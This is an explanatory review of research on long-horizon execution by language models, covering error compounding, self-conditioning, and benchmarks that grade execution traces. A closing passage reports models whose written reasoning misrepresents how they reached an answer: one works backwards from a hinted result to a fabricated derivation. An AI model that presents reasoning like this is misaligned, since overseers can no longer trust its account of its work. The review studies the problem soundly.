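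The design also made one part of the task harder, because a model that starts mid-run has no record of the unfinished calls and must work out from the pegs how far the recursive solution has got. With the iterative rule, it would need only the position, the direction of the cycle and whether the smallest disk moves next. Splitting a run into short pieces helps most when each piece includes all the information needed to continue.

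Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. On River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved cases with 100 pairs when the researchers used a boat that held four. The hardest case, five pairs with a boat that held three, has very few valid solutions. The number of moves alone therefore does not reliably predict how difficult a puzzle is for a model.

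Su and colleagues gave the models still more help. They let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, both without extended reasoning, make one move at a time through a tool. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move, so the models did not have to keep track of the disks. The models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated the same moves.

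A model that makes only legal moves but keeps returning to earlier positions is still tracking the state but lacks a working method for choosing the next move. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the solution all at once may have let the models draw on memorized sequences, which a step-by-step format interrupts. Both this study and the one with Gemini tested whether models could solve the puzzle, so neither shows how the models would have done if they had been given a rule for every move and told to follow it.

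### What the dispute settled

The token-budget arithmetic is no longer in serious doubt. The budget makes thirteen or more disks an unfair test, but it does not explain failure at eight. Judging by the programs they wrote for Lawsen, the models almost certainly knew the algorithm. Leading reasoning models of early 2025 could therefore state a short procedure correctly and still fail to produce the 255 moves it generates for eight disks.

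It remained unclear whether the models had made mistakes in following the supplied procedure or had used a different method. To find out, researchers would have had to check whether the reasoning followed the procedure call by call. Shojaee and colleagues analysed the solutions that appeared in the reasoning and located the first illegal moves, but a list of moves looks the same whether it comes from the pseudocode, an iterative rule or memory. Later researchers addressed this by requiring models to use a particular procedure and comparing their traces with it.

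Later in 2025, a system got past this limit and completed more than a million moves without an error. It asked a language model for one move at a time and gave it the rule for choosing each move.

The Tower of Hanoi is also a coarse measure of how many steps a model can carry out correctly. Each added disk roughly doubles the shortest solution, from 127 moves to 255 and then 511, with no lengths in between, and also changes the puzzle the model is given. To measure the decline in performance properly, researchers need a task in which they can add one step at a time and keep everything else the same.

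## Measuring how many steps a model can execute, from September 2025

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published a test in which a model keeps a running total and adds one number to it at each step, so the researchers could lengthen a run one step at a time. They wanted to know how a model's accuracy on a single step relates to the number of steps it can complete in a row. A short formula relates the two if the error rate stays the same throughout the run. In their experiments the error rate changed, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

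### From step accuracy to horizon length

The formula starts from the same compounding of errors that Dziri and colleagues described. If every step has the same probability p of being correct, errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, task accuracy after t steps is

p^t

To find the horizon length H for a chosen level of task accuracy s, set p^H equal to s. Taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

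H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. The table rounds up to whole steps.

| Step accuracy | Horizon length at 50% | Horizon length at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 |
| 99% | 69 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 224 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 2,232 |

A model needs a per-step accuracy of about 99.93% to have an even chance of completing the 1,023 steps of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

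When p is close to 1, the horizon length at a 50% success rate is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues call this the "illusion of diminishing returns" in their paper's title.

Errors compound in the same way when current models do tasks that also require planning. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long jobs in a computer terminal into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed about 74%. After six segments, 47% of Claude's runs were still free of failures, compared with 16% of GLM's.

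*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats a constant error rate as a baseline. If the rate is constant, a model has a half-life. With a half-life of 69 steps, half of the runs reach step 69 without an error and a quarter reach step 138. Departures from this curve can give hints about what a model is doing wrong.

### Where the assumptions fail

Steps in a program are rarely equally hard. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the solution strategy in the prompt and finds that errors cluster on a few hard steps. Suppose that in a 100-step run, 99 steps always succeed and one succeeds half the time. The average step accuracy is 99.5%, so the formula predicts that 61% of runs will be flawless, but only 50% will be.

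*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that accuracy falls more slowly than p^t because of a different kind of unevenness. Only about 5% to 10% of the tokens in a text depend on distant context, and the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. This is less reassuring for programs, because every step depends on the state before it, so a longer run contains more of the tokens that depend on distant context.

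Errors may also cluster in certain runs, which would make the formula too pessimistic. If half of all runs have a step accuracy of 100% and the other half 98%, the average is 99%. The formula then predicts that 37% of runs will be flawless after 100 steps, but 57% will be.

Models can also sometimes correct their mistakes. The formula counts a run as failed from the first error, but a user who only needs the result would accept a run that recovered. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) examines 23,392 attempts at tasks by ten models acting as agents, which choose and carry out actions themselves. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to about half on long ones, faster than a constant error rate would predict. The paper suggests that agents tended to persist in their errors.

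Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, points out that a success curve falls whether the error rate is constant or rising, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the curve. The better measure is the hazard, the chance of an error at a given step in runs that have had none so far.

Serval measured Qwen3-8B's error rates on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The error rate for codes and sums stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step in every part of the run on one of the two machines that Serval used. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. But the error rate for duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it, partly because repeats of codes from far back could only occur late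 in the run.

### A running sum with everything supplied

Sinha and colleagues' task leaves a model nothing to do except execute. They supplied the knowledge as a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. They supplied the plan by naming the words to use, which they call keys. On each turn, the model has to look up the value of the new key and add it to the total so far. If S(t) is the total after turn t and D(k) is the value of key k, then

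S(t) = S(t − 1) + D(k)

The total starts at 0. A run might begin like this:

| Turn | Key | Value | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 |

The researchers drew new values for every run, so a model could not have memorized the answers.

The experiment covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, with 100 runs per model. The models had to give the total without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Reaching it at turn 15 corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%.

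Accuracy on the first turn is a poor guide to accuracy on later turns because the total starts at 0, so the model only has to repeat the value it looks up. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two given numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up each number. The difficulty came from combining lookup and addition while keeping track of the total.

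Larger models executed considerably more steps, even though the prompt contained all the necessary knowledge and the smaller models could do each operation. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may contain redundant internal circuits whose errors cancel out. However, sampling several answers from a smaller model and taking the most common one did not produce the same gain.

Some recorded errors occurred because models wrote out their working despite the ban. Qwen3-8B in particular sometimes wrote a whole calculation, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total belonged, which the researchers marked as wrong. They found that format errors were not the main cause of failure overall. The general trends also held when they let the models write out their reasoning or had them always choose the most likely token.

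### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Step accuracy fell as the runs went on. One possible reason was that the context grew longer, which can make a model less accurate whatever the text contains. Another was that the context contained more of the model's own mistakes. In an ordinary run, these two changes happen together.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) warns against confusing the number of steps in a task with the number of tokens a model can take in. A task with many steps can fit into a short context if software summarizes or discards old material, and a long context may involve only a few steps. A test of long execution therefore has to show that it measures more than the effect of long text.

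Sinha and colleagues did this by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlling what share of them was wrong. They then measured accuracy on turn 100. When none of the artificial answers was wrong, a drop in accuracy since turn 1 could not be due to earlier mistakes. When they raised the share of wrong answers while keeping the history's length and format the same, any further drop had to come from the errors.

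Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than on turn 1 even when the history was correct, and it fell further the more errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model tends to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes.

The comparison between error rates is less confounded than the comparison between turns. The total is typically several hundred by turn 100, while turn 1 involves no addition, so some of the drop in accuracy with a correct history may come from harder arithmetic instead of longer context.

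Larger models were less affected by length, but not by self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but still became less accurate when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because language models are trained to produce a likely continuation of their context, and after many wrong totals another wrong total is likely. The same tendency allows models to learn from correct examples in a prompt.

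In self-conditioning, the model makes new mistakes, such as looking up the wrong value or adding incorrectly. This differs from carrying an old error forward. In each of 20 runs, Serval changed one of Qwen3-8B's counts to ten more than the true value. The model kept counting from the false value every time, and the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. Each of those later steps was correct given the number before it.

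Self-conditioning also cannot shorten the horizon length as Sinha and colleagues define it, because it starts only after the first mistake, and task accuracy counts only runs without mistakes. Qwen3-32B's short horizon must therefore have other causes, such as the growing context or the difficulty of keeping a total while looking up values. Self-conditioning does matter for average step accuracy, and for tasks in which a model could otherwise recover from a mistake.

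Many agent tasks are like this. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording its search query and paging through irrelevant results. These judgments are subjective, and an agent may repeat a bad action simply because it can't find a better one.

### Why thinking helped

The Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, as reasoning models. In this mode, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable regardless of what share of the earlier answers in the history were wrong, even when all of them were wrong.

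Sinha and colleagues propose two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern and more focused on getting the task right. Alternatively, the effect may occur because the software removes the model's reasoning on earlier turns from the context, so the model handles each new turn more independently.

Gemma 3 models that wrote a chain of thought remained vulnerable to self-conditioning. Unlike Qwen3, they had not been trained to think on every turn, and their earlier reasoning stayed in the context because they stopped writing a chain of thought when it was removed. Either difference could explain the result. A better test would be to leave a thinking model's earlier reasoning in its context and check whether self-conditioning returned.

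Sinha and colleagues also found that the thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to the answers from earlier turns. A model that ignores its last total has to add up all the keys again from the start. This protects it from false totals, but it differs from updating a running sum and takes more work on every turn.

Thinking does not protect models from every kind of error in the context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave reasoning models failed attempts at a problem before asking them to solve it. Their new solutions tended to contain similar errors, even when the prompt labelled the attempts as incorrect. The effect was strongest in smaller open-weight models, and weaker but still present in leading models. Here the failed attempts addressed the same problem that the model had to solve, so they offered a plausible method to copy as well as a bad example.

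In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong answers that seven open-weight models gave to multiple-choice questions repeated a mistake already in the context. Some matches would occur by chance, since these questions have few wrong options.

Experiments with planted histories also have a limit. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the self-conditioning experiments had no environment outside the text. In the running-sum task, the last total is both a record of the model's work and the current state, so correcting the record also corrects the state. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, correcting the record would not restore the file.

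### How many steps fit into one answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured how much a model could do in a single turn. They gave it a list of keys and asked for the total, using binary search to find the longest list for which the model was right at least 80% of the time. None of the models they tested could handle more than six keys without writing out their working. The table shows four reasoning models from 2025, along with the constant error rate per key that would produce each result.

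| Model | Keys at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

GPT-5 handled a list eighteen times as long as Gemini's, although the equivalent step accuracies, 99.99% and 99.81%, are almost the same. The exact lengths are uncertain because the researchers used only 20 to 50 runs for the leading models. A model that gets 16 of 20 runs right could have a true accuracy from about 56% to 94%. The difference between Claude and Grok may well be due to chance.

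These lengths also should not be compared directly with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because the threshold is 80% instead of 50%, the models could think, and only the final total had to be right. Performance also depends on how the same work is divided into turns. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of keys fixed and varied how many came in each turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma 3 12B did best at the two extremes and badly in between.

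A more basic problem is that a sum does not have to be computed step by step. A model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, so a transformer could in theory learn to do it in one pass. GPT-5 could add up the values for 2,176 keys, but it did not necessarily take that many steps one after another. Sinha and colleagues allowed thinking models 32,000 tokens per turn. If that limit applied to GPT-5, it had fewer than 15 tokens per key, which left little room to write out every lookup and addition.

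The version with one key per turn is harder to do in parallel because the model must give each total before it sees the next key. For single turns, Sinha and colleagues added a task that theorists believe lies outside TC⁰. Each key stands for a two-by-two matrix of numbers, and the model has to multiply the matrices in order. Without writing out its working, no model could multiply even two matrices. As before, thinking improved results greatly. However, the numbers grow with every multiplication, so longer runs also have harder steps.

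The researchers describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long execution in practice. The task has one kind of step, one variable and no branches. A real program may require a model to decide which line comes next, and agents face many possible actions of varying difficulty.

### Tests of newer models

Later tests use other tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 2,176 keys. In *Think Fast* (2026), leading models without a chain of thought could reliably follow data through only five or six links, which is about the number of keys such models could handle in 2025. Long runs therefore still depend on writing out the steps.

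In a test from *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026), a model reads a series of opening and closing brackets of 30 types and must state, at every position, which bracket would close the most recent unclosed one. The prompt supplies an algorithm that uses a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The accuracy of Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking fell rapidly as the series grew. The researchers could test them reliably only up to about 1,000 brackets, because reasoning used up much of the output limit. As in the Tower of Hanoi dispute, failure on the longest inputs may be partly due to that limit.

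The kind of step affects the horizon at least as much as the number of steps. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. The strongest models had a step accuracy above 92% when tracking positions in space or following symbolic pointers. On chains of relations, such as "A is taller than B, and B is taller than C", the best model reached only 86.3%. The formula converts that to a horizon length of 4.7 steps, the figure Chapra and colleagues report.

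The closest successor to the running sum is StateBench, which *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces. It gives a model a long list of assignments to variables and asks for their final values. There are four levels:

- Each variable keeps its initial value.
- An assignment can replace a value with a new one, as in x = 4.
- An assignment can add to the current value, as in x = x + 5, with the total wrapping around at a maximum.
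- Two variables can swap values.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the first two levels. On additions and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The difference makes sense because when a variable's value is only ever replaced, a model can find the final value from the last assignment alone, but with additions, every earlier assignment affects the result.

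An assignment takes several tokens, so inputs of that size probably contain thousands of updates, spread over several variables. These results therefore don't mean that the newer models add less reliably than GPT-5 did. But the models of late 2026 still had a limit on running sums, and they reached it on inputs that fit in their context windows.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on MD5, an algorithm in which each step depends on the one before. MD5 turns a text into a short code called a hash over 64 rounds, each of which changes four large numbers. The model had to run the algorithm by making 196 calls to simple tools. In the basic version, the tools did the arithmetic and the model had to pass the right numbers from one call to the next.

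Of the 34 runs that produced a hash, 21 produced the correct one. If errors were equally likely at every call, this would mean an accuracy of 99.75% per call and a horizon length of about 280 calls. Another 71 runs produced no hash because the model went in circles or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted the run during development. Pai and Xian leave these out. If all 71 counted as failures, the horizon length would be about 84 calls, so a reported horizon can depend heavily on how researchers treat unfinished runs.

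The success rate also collapsed when the software didn't keep the model's earlier reasoning in the context. Qwen3's thinking models had managed the running-sum task without their earlier reasoning, but in that task the history contained all the keys and a single running total. In MD5, the model also has to keep track of which round it is in and which of the four numbers goes where, and it probably used its earlier reasoning for that.

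Because Pai and Xian compared every call with a correct run, they could see where the model went wrong. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none produced the correct hash. Errors that recur at the same place are neither random nor equally likely at every step, and checking only the final hash would not have revealed this pattern.

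## Checking every step of the trace, 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, researchers sometimes checked a model's written steps, but mostly to explain a score based on answers. Much of the training behind reasoning models also depends on answers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct answers and well-formatted output, regardless of the content of its reasoning. From 2025, several benchmarks therefore graded the trace itself or asked about states in the middle of a run.

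### Traces without a single error

Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *L0-Reasoning Bench*, generated Python functions from a small grammar and asked models to write out complete runs. They kept every line easy. The variables hold whole numbers, lists of whole numbers or true-or-false values, and no line combines several operations. The only operators are +, −, == and !=, because models had trouble with others, such as multiplication and "less than". A function in this style might be:

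```
1  def f(x, items):
2      n = 0
3      go = n != 2
4      while go:
5          items.append(x)
6          x = x + 3
7          n = n + 1
8          go = n != 2
9      return items
```

Each step of the trace gives the line number and, if a variable changes, its new value. With x = 4 and items = [9], the run is:

```
2: n = 0
3: go = True
4:
5: items = [9, 4]
6: x = 7
7: n = 1
8: go = True
4:
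5: items = [9, 4, 7]
6: x = 10
7: n = 2
8: go = False
4:
9:
```

The last "4:" is the check that ends the loop. It changes no variable, so a model can leave it out and still return the right list. GPT-4o and o3-mini often skipped this check, even though the prompt contained four complete traces of the same function on other inputs.

The L0-Bench benchmark has 2,000 traces with a mean length of 125.8 steps. They are in four groups, which average 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. A trace counts as correct only if it matches the real run from beginning to end. Sun and colleagues also counted the correct steps before the first error. Some of their results for 20 models, averaged over all four groups, are below.

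| Model | Flawless traces | Steps before first error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 95.1% | 118.6 |
| o1 | 92.0% | 122.2 |
| QwQ-32B, thinking | 86.6% | 120.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not thinking | 86.1% | 114.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 112.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.0% | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 33.2 |

Claude with thinking wrote more flawless traces than o1 but fewer correct steps before its first error, so its failures must have come earlier. Dividing the missing steps by the share of failed runs gives about 147 lost steps per failure for Claude and 45 for o1. The average trace has fewer than 147 steps, so Claude's few failures were apparently long runs that went wrong near the start. This looks more like a response in the wrong format, or one that reached a length limit, than a slip in the middle of a run.

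All models did worse on longer traces. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, fell from just over 95% in the shortest group to 82% in the longest. A constant error rate per step would have produced a much steeper decline, from 95% at 13 steps to about 38% at 246.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether more example traces and voting would improve accuracy. With Llama 3.1 70B, raising the number of example traces from 2 to 32 improved accuracy in the shortest group from 49% to 76%. In the longest group, accuracy peaked at 39% with 8 examples and fell to 23% with 32, although that prompt still fit into the model's context. Voting helped more consistently. Running QwQ-32B 31 times and taking the most common trace raised accuracy from 86.6% to 96.1%. The same method raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from 56.8% to 83.5%, and on 97.8%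 of the problems, at least one of that model's 31 attempts was flawless. Increasing the number of votes beyond about 64 added little.

Preventing QwQ-32B from thinking cut its accuracy to 23.3%. This drop overstates the benefit of thinking, because Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, reached 50.4% without it. A model trained to think first seems to do especially badly when made to answer at once. Thinking also takes time: one reasoning model took 29 minutes on the shortest group, compared with about 3 minutes for Qwen2.5-32B. A strict trace format can use fewer tokens than free reasoning. On the short functions of CRUXEval, *CWM* reports an average of 497 tokens for a full trace and 1,164 for reasoning in ordinary language. The paper's model, which was trained on execution traces, matched the real steps more than 96% of the time.

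L0-Bench gives each model four example traces, all from the function under test, so a model might continue their pattern without reading the code. Qwen2.5-32B still got some traces right when it was shown only the examples and not the code. Accuracy fell, even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the code was kept but the examples came from other functions. The main scores are therefore probably higher than these models would have reached from the program alone.

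### Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

In May 2026, Panda and colleagues tested language models on procedures with no loops, branches or lists. Each procedure starts with two numbers and applies one arithmetic operation per step to earlier results. They generated 55,000 examples with 5 to 95 steps and gave them to 15 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. The models' average accuracy on first answers fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

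They also varied how far back a step could reach for its inputs, which they call look-back. With a look-back of 7, a step can use any two of the last seven values. Going from a look-back of 1 to longer ones, up to 7, lowered average accuracy by 23.85 points. The number of steps and the mix of operations stayed the same, so the models probably had trouble finding the right earlier value.

Some of the decline with length comes from harder arithmetic rather than from having more steps. Models did about 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. In procedures made only of multiplications, the median correct answer is about 6 × 10³¹ and the largest is about 10¹⁹⁰, so a late multiplication is far harder than an early one.

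### Missing answers, early answers and skipped steps

The models had to put their answer between two tags. Between 5 and 95 steps, the share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 points, while accuracy fell by 43. Missing answers could therefore explain up to 57% of the decline, though some of those runs would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had the largest drop, 61 points. The models could write 32,768 tokens, and if a run reached that limit without a correct answer, Panda and colleagues repeated it with the longest context the model supported. This makes it less likely that a tight limit caused most of the missing answers.

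OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model that often answered almost at once without showing any steps, had the highest accuracy, 60.0%. The missing steps may be due to contradictory instructions in the prompt, which first requires the model to show all intermediate steps and then states that "the output must contain only the tagged answer".

A model can answer early without skipping steps. Three other models, including Qwen3-4B, typically wrote all the steps and gave an answer within the first 100 to 200 tokens, then kept writing for a long time. Continuing rarely helped. Accepting a correct answer anywhere in the response, instead of scoring only the first answer, barely changed average accuracy.

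To detect skipped steps, the researchers compared the number of labels such as "Step 12" with the number of steps in the procedure. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of responses with the right number of labels fell by 54 points for Qwen3-4B and 57 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Panda and colleagues conclude that errors in long procedures come more from incomplete runs than from wrong arithmetic. Counting labels can't fully support this conclusion, because a trace can have all 95 labels but wrong values from the second step on, or no labels but every correct value. Comparing each step with a real run, as in L0-Bench, would distinguish incomplete runs from wrong arithmetic.

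### What the average hides

The fall from 63% to 20% looks steep, but it is far too shallow for a constant error rate. An accuracy of 63% at 5 steps corresponds to a step accuracy of 91.2%. A run of 95 steps is nineteen times as long, so the formula for independent errors predicts

0.63¹⁹ ≈ 0.00015

or about 0.02%. The measured figure is more than a thousand times as high.

One reason is that the average covers very unequal models. Over all procedures, accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B to 60.0% for gpt-oss-120b. If two models each follow the formula exactly, but one gets 99% of its steps right and the other 79%, their average accuracy does not follow the formula. At 5 steps the average is 63%. At 95 steps the weaker model's accuracy is close to zero, but the stronger one still completes 38% of its runs, so the average is 19%.

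Failures unrelated to length have a similar effect. If a model fails a third of the time on every procedure, for example because it ignores the requested format, its accuracy at 5 steps is lower, but its other runs are no less reliable. The table compares the three cases. In the last column, 33% of attempts fail regardless of length, and the rest have a step accuracy of 98.75%.

| Steps | One constant error rate | Average of two unequal models | 33% fail at any length |
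|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 25 | 10% | 39% | 49% |
| 45 | 1.6% | 32% | 38% |
| 95 | 0.02% | 19% | 20% |

The real data probably contain both effects. Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B did so badly at every length that their accuracy could not fall much further. Missing answers don't belong in the last column, since they became more common as the procedures grew. Combining addition with multiplication also flattens the curve, just as combining strong and weak models does. The average therefore can't be used to estimate step accuracy or horizon length for any of the 15 models. That would require one model's results on one kind of procedure.

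### Correct outputs and wrong states

Another way to examine the steps of a run is to ask the model about them. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 programming problems in *CoRE*, a benchmark published in July 2026. For each problem, they collected about four Python functions that do the same job in different ways, 255 in all. For example, one function might find the largest number in a list by keeping a running maximum, and another by sorting the list and returning the last item. Given [4, 9, 2], both return 9, but they pass through different states.

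Under the strict score, a model passes a problem only if it predicts the right outputs for every version. GPT-5, answering without a chain of thought, was right on 95.4% of versions and passed 84.6% of problems. Each problem has four versions, so a model with that accuracy on versions would pass about 82% of problems if its errors were independent. Independent errors are therefore enough to explain GPT-5's gap, though Gao and colleagues interpret such gaps as a lack of robustness to different ways of writing the same program.

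Models usually did best on code written by models from their own family. OpenAI's models, for example, scored 98.2% on code by OpenAI's models. An interpreter that only followed the rules of Python would do equally well whoever wrote the program. Familiar style does not fully explain the scores, though, because other models tended to get their second-best scores on OpenAI's code, which suggests that this code was also easier.

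The benchmark has 243 questions about intermediate states, such as which value a given line assigns in the second iteration of a loop. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 answered 19.0% of them correctly, compared with 84.6% of the questions about outputs. Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution". With a chain of thought, GPT-5 answered 64.9% of the questions about states correctly.

This gap suggests substitution, but not conclusively. Questions about the state and the output are separate tasks, so we can't infer from a wrong answer to one how the model reached the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much worse than GPT-5 at outputs, yet got 61.9% of the states right without a chain of thought, which is hard to explain if the state score measures depth of execution. When the models could write out their reasoning, seven of the eight scored between 63% and 68% on states, although their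 strict output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. Ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers could have limited the state scores to about the same level, even though people had checked the questions.

Newer models still do worse on states than on outputs. In October 2026, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, reported results on 400 cases, most of them from programming contests. Each case has a short input and a long one. For the long input, the models also had to give the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and again just after it. None of them could run code. With reasoning turned on, they scored as follows:

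| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

With reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly gave only 7.8% of the states inside loops. Scores for outputs and states differ partly because a state answer is correct only if all of its values are.

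Even a correct state does not prove that a model went through the loop. One of the contest programs reads a string of zeros and ones and adds to a total after each character. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. After k repetitions of "01" the total is always k × (k + 1), so it ends at 501 × 502, or 251,502. A model that notices this pattern after a few rounds can skip the rest and work out the state at any point. Chen and colleagues therefore write that accuracy cannot show whether a model simulated the program, found a formula or recognized the algorithm.

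### Simulating a small machine

Contest programs often have patterns that a model can exploit or may already have learned. In *TempoBench*, Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025) instead used software to build machines from logical specifications. Each is a Mealy machine, which reads an input at every step and looks up its output and next state in a fixed table. In their example, a bot handles proposed changes to a program. If the tests pass and a reviewer approves while the bot is in its idle state, it outputs "proceed" and moves to the review state. From there, any input produces "hold" and leads to the merged state.

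A model receives the table and a series of inputs and must write the output and new state at every step. A response that the grading software cannot read scores zero.

| Model | Correct steps | Flawless traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 78.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 33.2% |
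| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.3% | 36.2% |

The two rows for DeepSeek-V3.2 show almost the same step accuracy, which on its own would make the model look equally reliable with and without reasoning, but the errors were distributed differently. With reasoning, nearly every run was either perfect or worthless, which suggests that unreadable responses were more to blame than mistakes in individual steps. Without reasoning, the errors were spread over most of the runs.

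Holzer and colleagues also hid parts of the table. For DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, step accuracy fell from 79.5% with the full table to 47.2% with half of it and 31.8% with a quarter. This is good evidence that the model had been using the rules in the prompt, since accuracy would have fallen less if it had relied on memory.

The same models did badly at identifying which inputs were necessary for an output. For example, no input matters in the bot's review state, because every input produces "hold". DeepSeek-R1, which got 96.0% of simulated steps right, identified the necessary inputs in only 32.1% of the steps where some input did matter. The most common mistake was listing inputs that made no difference.

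### What a correct trace proves

Even when every step of a trace is correct, the model's answer may not depend on those steps. In an example from Panda and colleagues, Mistral-7B had to run a five-step procedure on 8 and 7. It answered 12, worked through all five steps correctly to get 8, and then answered 12 again. The trace cannot have produced the answer, because the answer came first and the trace contradicts it. If the model had first answered 8, the same trace would have looked like the source of its answer.

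Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out the conditions written reasoning must meet to be a faithful account of how a model reached its answer. Changing a step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should result from the steps, and the text should include every important cause. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, though they note that an account of a model's bad reasoning can be faithful without being sound. Checking a trace against a real run of the program tests only the soundness condition.

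Their examples include a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity behind 36 + 59. Part of the network worked with approximate sizes, in effect adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other parts calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying. That method is correct and gives the right result, but the description leaves out much of what the network did.

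The model gave this description after the fact, unlike a trace, which a model writes as it works. A model that reaches 95 by estimating and writes it down can still use 95 in the next line, just as a processor can run a program correctly whatever the design of its adding circuit. For executing a program, it matters more whether each written state follows from the previous one.

In another case that Barez and colleagues describe, the prompt for a trigonometry problem included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. A model that has memorized the result of a well-known program could fill in a trace in the same way.

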